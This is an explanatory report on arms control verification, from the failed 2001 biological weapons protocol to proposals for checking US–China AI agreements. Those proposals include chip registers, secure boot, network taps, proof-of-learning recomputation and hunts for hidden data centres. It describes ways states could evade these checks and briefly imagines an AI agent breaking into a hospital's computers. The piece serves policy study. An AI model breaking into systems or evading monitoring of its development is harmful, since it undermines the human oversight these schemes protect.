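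Governments can also accept only part of what a good source tells them. UNSCOM's chairman questioned Kamal for about three hours in Amman, according to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995). Kamal told him that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials often cited Kamal's defection as proof that Iraq had deceived inspectors, but seldom mentioned his statement that the weapons had been destroyed.

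### The protocol of 2001

In 1995 the Convention's members began negotiating a protocol that would add inspections. By 2001 the chairman had a full draft. Under it, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would visit some of them, and any member could request an investigation of a suspected violation. Most of the countries wanted to finish the talks using this draft.

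On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol "even with changes", the Acronym Institute reports. The United States objected that the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify and would do little to deter a state that wanted biological weapons. A cheating state would leave its secret laboratory off the list, and other governments might be reassured by clean visits to the laboratories it had declared. The United States also objected that the draft would put "national security and confidential business information at risk", according to AP's *US Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Accord* (2001). The talks, which worked by consensus, then collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

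Supporters replied that inspections could deter cheating even if they often failed to detect it, because a government considering a secret programme would be less sure of keeping it hidden. They also noted that the draft let a site protect its secrets, for example by covering equipment. At that month's congressional hearing, the former arms negotiator James Leonard accepted that the protocol was imperfect but said he thought it would still leave the United States more secure, according to a State Department news summary published with Mahley's testimony in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley, 2001).

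The same inspections could be both too weak and too intrusive, though some critics thought this contradictory. A visitor might learn a drug company's methods without ever hearing of a weapons laboratory elsewhere. The evidence from the 1990s doesn't settle the argument. The Soviet visits suggest that hosts can prepare a site well enough to leave visitors uncertain, even when a defector has told them what to look for. Iraq suggests that persistent inspectors can expose a false story, but UNSCOM had broad powers of entry, backed by sanctions, and the protocol would have offered much less. The American worry about secrets was also more concrete than it sounded in Geneva. The germ plant in Nevada was one of several secret defence projects that the press revealed that September, and some arms control experts doubted that all of them were legal under the Convention.

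### An AI verification system

For more than two decades after that, the United States opposed talks on verification. Then, on 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Jean Pascal Zanders, an arms control researcher who has attended the Convention's meetings for 29 years, reports in *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026) that the White House released no document on the proposal and that the American delegation submitted no working paper to the December meetings in Geneva.

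The delegation did hold a lunchtime event there on 15 December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested AI could help states fill in the voluntary reports they exchange each year, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. On verification, he called for new thinking but did not mention AI. The American speakers also sidestepped questions about how anyone would test such a system or maintain trust in it.

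Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could help the convention's members collect and compare information, but can't create a verification regime they haven't agreed to. For example, software could search trade records for countries that import far more growth medium than their hospitals and factories need, and it might have flagged Iraq's purchases years earlier. But UNSCOM also had to count the drums in Iraq and demand an explanation for the missing ones. Without a right to do that, governments would have no way to resolve a suspicion raised by the software.

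A working group that the members set up in 2022 has come closer to discussing such rights. By February 2026 its members had agreed that the next review conference, due in 2027, should create another group to work on compliance and verification, but they disagreed about what it should cover. The United States wanted to concentrate on the articles that ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in August the United States also questioned a reference to "legally-binding" measures, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's promise to enforce the Convention.

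By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, at least informally. The figure overstates their progress, because every agreed paragraph is provisional until the whole text passes, and any one country can block it. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, and the remaining disputes include trade restrictions, which the members have argued about for decades. The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the conference that created the group, warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". Even if the delegates agree, the Convention will still have no inspectors, because the agreement would only set up a new group to discuss what inspectors might do.

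## Checking an AI agreement between states

Inspectors checking whether a state is keeping an AI agreement could start by counting AI chips, much as nuclear inspectors count fuel rods. Only a few companies can make the best chips, and a large training run needs thousands of them for months. Chips also don't multiply, unlike bacteria, which can grow back into a stockpile from a single vial.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases a detailed proposal on this idea. They rejected tracking electricity because it has too many other uses, and algorithms because they take up almost no space. Their working paper draws on 18 interviews with experts and had not gone through formal peer review when they released it. It covers only "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Checking smaller projects would take more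 precise methods and more intrusion into ordinary people's computers.

Suppose the United States and China agree that no training run may pass 10^26 operations until evaluators have tested the partly trained model for dangerous abilities. A state could break this rule in four ways:

1. It declares a run falsely, for example by reporting half the operations the run actually used.
2. It declares the run truthfully but skips the test, or ignores a bad result, and hopes that nobody notices.
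3. It uses chips that inspectors know about for a run that it doesn't declare.
4. It uses chips that inspectors don't know about.

Baker and colleagues adapted this scheme from one the IAEA uses and kept its distinction between correctness and completeness. Inspectors have to check that the declared computing complies with the rule and that there is no undeclared computing.

A cheating state needs only one method that works, so it will pick the one that inspectors are worst at detecting. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations, 95% of skipped tests and 90% of secret runs on known chips, but only 30% of hidden sites, their chance of catching a state that picks its best option is 30%, and better checks on declared runs would not raise it. The state might also split a forbidden run between known and hidden chips so that neither part looks large. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing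 a margin for this, for instance by designing each check to detect violations half the size of the one that matters.

### Six layers of checks

The proposal combines six *layers*. Each layer is a set of related methods that, if fully developed, could cover all four kinds of violation on its own.

| Layer | How it works | What it could detect | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in the chips** | Chips run only approved system software and sign a record of their work | False declarations and undeclared runs | Design flaws, or tampering during manufacture |
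| **Network taps** | Attached devices log a random sample of the data passing between chips | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Tampering with the devices; work that imitates the declared traffic |
| **Analog sensors** | Attached devices measure power use, temperature and similar signals, while trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | More computing than the declared work needs | A run small enough to disappear in the measurement error |
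| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff can report violations confidentially and may receive a reward | Any violation that staff know about | A small, loyal or frightened team |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Inconsistent accounts | Staff who lie well |
| **National intelligence** | Each state uses its own spies and intercepted messages | Any violation that leaves traces | Good secrecy; other countries' distrust of secret evidence |

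Chip features would give inspectors the most direct view. With *secure boot*, a chip starts up only with approved software, which could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Developers have already released a limited version of such certificates. Under a stricter design, chips would stop working unless they regularly received permission, so a hidden site would soon become useless. But whoever grants permission could also switch off another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting inspectors see the permissions but not refuse them.

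Taps and sensors can be fitted to chips that companies already own, but they provide no information about buildings where nobody has installed them. To find hidden sites, these methods rely on following chips from the factory to their destruction, or on sealed server cases that block forbidden work.

Redundancy helps a great deal if the layers fail independently. If each has a 50% chance of catching a violation, six independent layers have a 98% chance. There is some reason to expect independence, because a flaw in a chip doesn't make an engineer keep a secret, and an engineer's loyalty doesn't remove a mismatch in a power reading. But some layers could fail together. Taps and sensors could both depend on the same trusted computers to analyse their data, and a small team that keeps quiet could defeat all three layers that rely on people. If each of these groups works or fails as a unit, the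 six layers amount to three independent ones, and the chance of detection falls to 88%.

### Counting on someone to talk

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so states could start them sooner than the other methods. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how likely each is to report it. The sampling formula from the first section applies to people as well as records. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting a violation within a year, a violation known to 200 people has an 87% chance of being reported that year, while one known to 20 people has an 18% chance.

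Even 1% may be far too high for a repressive state. Biopreparat had more than 30,000 staff, but it stayed secret for about 15 years, until Vladimir Pasechnik defected. Many of his colleagues may not have known the program's purpose, but the case suggests that a program can stay secret among thousands of people if reporting it means leaving the country for good.

Soviet scientists, however, had no safe way to report, and nobody had promised them a reward. Baker and colleagues propose programmes in which staff privately report only specified kinds of violation. This would be a smaller step for an employee than defecting or going to the press, and a government could tolerate it more easily. The government would still have to refrain from hunting down the people who reported. Fewer people may also know about a secret project over time, since a project that leaves more of its engineering to AI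 needs fewer engineers.

Interviews could help if inspectors choose whom to question and interview each person separately. According to the working paper, better lie detectors might also help, but governments could abuse them.

### Repeating part of a training run

To check a declared run, inspectors don't have to repeat all of it. Computer scientists have worked on a method called *proof of learning*, in which trusted hardware repeats randomly chosen parts. It could work as follows:

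1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, called *checkpoints*. It also keeps the data and code used between each checkpoint and the next.
2. The developer gives inspectors a *hash* of each file, a short code calculated from the contents. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them.
3. After the run, an inspector picks some segments at random. The developer has already committed to the whole record, so it can't tidy up the chosen segments.
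4. The developer loads the files for those segments onto computers that both sides trust, and the inspector confirms that the hashes match.
5. The trusted computers start from one checkpoint, repeat the training and compare the result with the next checkpoint in the record.

Let *W* be the recorded weights at the end of a segment and *W′* the weights that the trusted computers get. The segment passes if

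‖*W′* − *W*‖ < *ε*

The tolerance *ε* has to be above zero because two honest runs can differ slightly. Computers round their results, and chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order. If *ε* is too small, honest developers fail the check, and if it is too large, a forger could pass.

The sampling formula also gives the number of segments to repeat. If 5% of segments are false, repeating about 60 at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, repeating 60 gives a 6% chance.

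The time and storage needed for checking depend on how finely the developer divides the run. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations has 1,000 segments and the inspectors have 1,000 trusted chips, each capable of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Repeating 60 segments would take almost six months. If the run were divided into 100,000 segments, repeating 60 would take less than two days, but the developer would have to store 100 times as many checkpoints. If each checkpoint takes up 10 terabytes, as it might for a model with a trillion weights, storage rises from 10 petabytes to 1,000. Using 10,000 segments might be a tolerable compromise, with about 17 days of checking and 100 petabytes of storage.

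If every sampled segment passes, inspectors have good evidence that the declared data and code produced most of the declared model. They also need to confirm that the run started from random weights, not from a model already trained in secret. A developer might also forge data or code that passes this partial check. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries among the unsolved research problems.

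Recomputation also can't show whether the model is safe. For the agreement in this example, inspectors would have to run the required tests on the checkpoint saved just before 10^26 operations, again on trusted computers. The signed record would show whether training resumed before the tests were complete. Evaluation awareness would still be a problem, because repeating a model's training exactly would reproduce it.

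Recomputation also can't detect a second run that the developer never mentioned, which the sensors are meant to catch. If a data centre is doing more than it declares, the declared work will seem oddly slow, or the chips will use more power than that work needs. The sensor readings give inspectors an estimate of the total computing that doesn't come from the company's own records.

The estimate has to be precise enough to rule out a large hidden run. In the earlier example of a company with 100,000 chips, an unexplained 5% of a year's computing was too little for a run of 10^26 operations, so errors in the power readings would have to stay within a similar margin.

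### A hidden site with 10,000 chips

Suppose a state builds a secret site with 10,000 of these chips. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site draws 14 megawatts. It can complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days, using nearly 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

A satellite might show a new building with large transformers and more cooling equipment than a warehouse needs. But a factory or an ordinary commercial data centre can also draw 14 megawatts, and satellite images don't show what the computers inside are doing. Baker and colleagues treat the images as a supplement to the six layers because they are less robust than the layers.

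Grid records might reveal a training run, because it draws a steady load day and night. However, China generates more than 1,000 gigawatts on average, so a 14-megawatt load is less than one part in 70,000. Inspectors could not find it in national totals and would need records for individual sites, which the inspected state controls. Many industrial plants also run around the clock, so their records could look similar.

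Chip sales are a better lead. Baker and colleagues put the price of an Nvidia H100 at roughly $30,000, so the hidden site's 10,000 chips alone would cost $300 million. They cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, so the site would contain the equivalent of about 0.25% of Nvidia's sales for that year. If inspectors had a complete register of those 4 million chips and asked to see 1,200 at random, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one from the hidden site.

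The owner would then have to explain why that chip was missing, and the explanation might be innocent. If companies have scrapped 1% of their chips without keeping proper records, the sample of 1,200 will contain about 12 such chips and only three from the hidden site. A register therefore works much better if owners have to prove that they destroyed the chips they scrapped. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with nuclear material that sticks to the pipes.

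The clues are more useful together. Suppose 2,000 buildings in a country draw about as much power as the hidden site. If satellite images rule out 90% of the innocent ones, and records for individual sites rule out 90% of the rest, about 20 remain. Inspectors could visit 20 buildings in a few weeks if the agreement let them in. Without that right, they could not settle their suspicions, as happened with the suspected waste sites in North Korea.

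For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating steps. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown. Partial penalties are another option. Each step gives an innocent state a chance to clear itself before the dispute gets worse, but the process also gives a guilty state more time, and the hidden site could finish its run in 290 days.

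### A threshold that shrinks

The amount of computing needed for a given ability falls as researchers find better methods. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient each year. After *t* years, a developer can match what once took 10^26 operations with only

10^26 / 3^*t*

That is 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and about 1.1 × 10^25 after two. The hidden site could then train an equally capable model in 32 days instead of 290, or still take 290 days but use only about 1,100 chips and 1.6 megawatts. A site that small barely meets Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale computing and would be far harder to find.

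A 5% margin of error at a declared data centre with 100,000 chips would become inadequate even sooner. It could hide a training run of 6 × 10^25 operations, which after one year would be enough to train a model that once took 10^26. After two years, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the data centre's computing to rule out a hidden run that could train such a model.

Lowering the threshold every year would bring more and more companies, and eventually universities, under the agreement, but leaving it unchanged would let increasingly capable models escape testing each year. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can block a particular ability forever. They see verification as a way to learn about new abilities at the frontier first, so that governments can prepare defences before the abilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could restrict chip production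 or expensive research into better algorithms. The working paper calls this costly, and research into algorithms would be much harder for inspectors to observe than chip production.

Limiting the number of training operations may also be the wrong rule. Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in what they can do, so an inspector could verify the count without learning which model is more dangerous. Baker and colleagues leave the choice of rules to others, but their methods would work for many rules about a model, its data or its code. The parties could use test results alongside the operation count.

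### Old chips and scattered computers

Companies already own millions of chips that no treaty body has registered, and some have changed hands several times. If the world's total computing power doubled every year, the share held in these chips would fall from all of it to an eighth in three years. But better algorithms would also make the old chips more useful. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could do 27 times as much useful training after three years, as long as they kept working. Starting a register now would help more than starting one later, because each year of delay adds another year's sales to the unregistered stock.

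A state could also spread its chips over many sites. If it divided the 10,000 chips among 20 buildings, each would draw only 0.7 megawatts, and satellites would be little help in finding them. But the chips would still be missing from the register, and running 20 sites would probably mean more people who could reveal the project. Baker and colleagues count scattered chips as one cluster if a single organisation controls them. Their methods might miss a project that needs only a few hundred chips in total.

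### Secrets and untrusted hardware

Governments will worry that foreign inspectors might steal their models. The proposed solution is to run the tests on a small group of trusted computers inside a guarded room. The inspecting state supplies the computers, so it can trust the result, while the inspected state controls everything that leaves the room. The output might be a single "pass" or "fail" for each test.

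An answer like that carries at most one bit of information. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, contains 8 trillion bits, so copying it through 1,000 such answers a day would take more than 20 million years. But a spy might not need the whole model. A written description of a valuable training method might fit into 3,000 characters, or about 24,000 bits, which could leak in 24 days. The inspected state should therefore check the content of the answers as well as their number, and it can do this best when it knows what each test should output.

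Declaring where data centres are could also give an enemy a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. However, both of those states could retaliate if attacked. A weaker state may find the Cold War example unconvincing, because Iran allowed inspections of its nuclear sites and other countries later bombed them.

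The technical layers also fail if someone has compromised the hardware, and hardware security has a poor record. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security features. Makers of fast chips have a commercial reason to put speed ahead of security, and they often cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. If 4 million chips turned out to be unfit for verification, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

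Trust in the chip supplier is an even bigger problem between the United States and China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese buyers are ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China tries to build up its own chip industry (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If each country trains on chips from its own factories, each side's inspectors would have to trust security features designed in the other country.

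Separate monitoring devices are a better starting point for these two countries. A power meter or network tap does one thing and doesn't have to be fast, so engineers from both sides could agree on a simple design, watch its assembly and take random units apart. They could also replace a faulty meter without replacing the expensive chip it monitors. This makes the devices easier to trust, but Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around both chip features and attached devices until research has made substantial progress.

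### How soon it could work

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need simple monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, checked by all parties, that can run tests without exposing secrets.

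They reach this conclusion despite four pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too. Their scheme therefore has to cover small data centres, whereas Baker and colleagues cover only large-scale computing. If scattered training becomes easy, the Oxford approach will be more useful, but it will also require monitoring in many more buildings.

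The "Yes" depends on governments making a serious effort, and the five years begin when they do. Harack and colleagues are less hopeful about some other agreements. They think a system for detecting AI emergencies might be verifiable after five years, and that rules on AI weapons would be verifiable only to a limited extent even then.

Two earlier papers are more useful for deciding what to do before the technology is ready. In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues sorted ten verification methods by how much cooperation they need. Satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers need little or no consent from the suspected state. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need that state's permission. The remaining two, checking where chips are and having chips report on their own use, need special rules for the hardware. In the hidden-site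 example, methods that need no consent produced the list of 20 suspicious buildings, and only an inspection could have shortened it.

Later that year, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worries about AI causing human extinction, examined how states could verify three example policy goals. They argued that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. If nobody has a trustworthy network tap, for example, inspectors could stay at the data centre. A government frightened enough to let inspectors in could therefore reach an agreement sooner than the Oxford timetable implies, though it would have to expose more of its secrets.

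The papers agree that verification is worth developing, but that is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people wrote much of the literature. Miles Brundage of AVERI co-wrote the Oxford report and Baker and colleagues' paper, and Scher co-wrote the Oxford and MIRI reports. Governments would learn more from further experiments than from another survey of the options. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined have tried out confidential evaluations, but the participants wanted the test to work. Baker and colleagues call for trials in which skilled attackers try to defeat the equipment, which would be much closer to the conditions of a treaty between rivals.

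### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but they haven't announced a limit on training or a right to inspect anything. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, with chip export controls kept out. Within a week, the two governments had announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and wanted the next exchange by November, while China calls it the AI dialogue and said the exchange would be "in November".

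An incident channel between governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital's computers in the other, the first country's government could quickly call to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But the channel works only if each government reports truthfully and knows what its own companies are doing. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that the US and China would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

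There are no inspectors at present, but the channel might later help with verification, because Baker and colleagues recommend that inspectors who find something ambiguous start by asking for an explanation.

Bessent came closer to the example agreement in a speech before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to share best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Neither side would have to use the other's tests or let anyone check whether it had. Still, Harack and colleagues consider agreements to share knowledge of AI risks verifiable today, if the country sharing it can accept the risk of misuse. Common tests would also be useful later, because two governments can't verify that a model has passed a test if they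 disagree about what the test is.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

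This is the most specific limit on AI to come out of the talks, and Harack and colleagues consider this kind of limit among the hardest to verify. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre but can't easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. The two governments may still benefit from the understanding if each wants to avoid an automated war anyway, but neither could rely on it to restrain the other.

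Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details of their contents or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Days earlier in Shenzhen, he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". An agreement with inspectors seems hard to reconcile with that position, though he might accept a deal between two countries more readily than a global body.

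Competition over chips makes a deal harder. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including its limits on computing power that Chinese organisations rent abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Baker and colleagues argue that verification could eventually ease this conflict, because a government that can check how buyers use its chips has less reason to ban sales altogether. American exporters and Chinese buyers would both gain if sales were allowed.

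Some researchers are preparing for such a deal. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines how the two countries could check each other's safety commitments and what they can learn from past cooperation. Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
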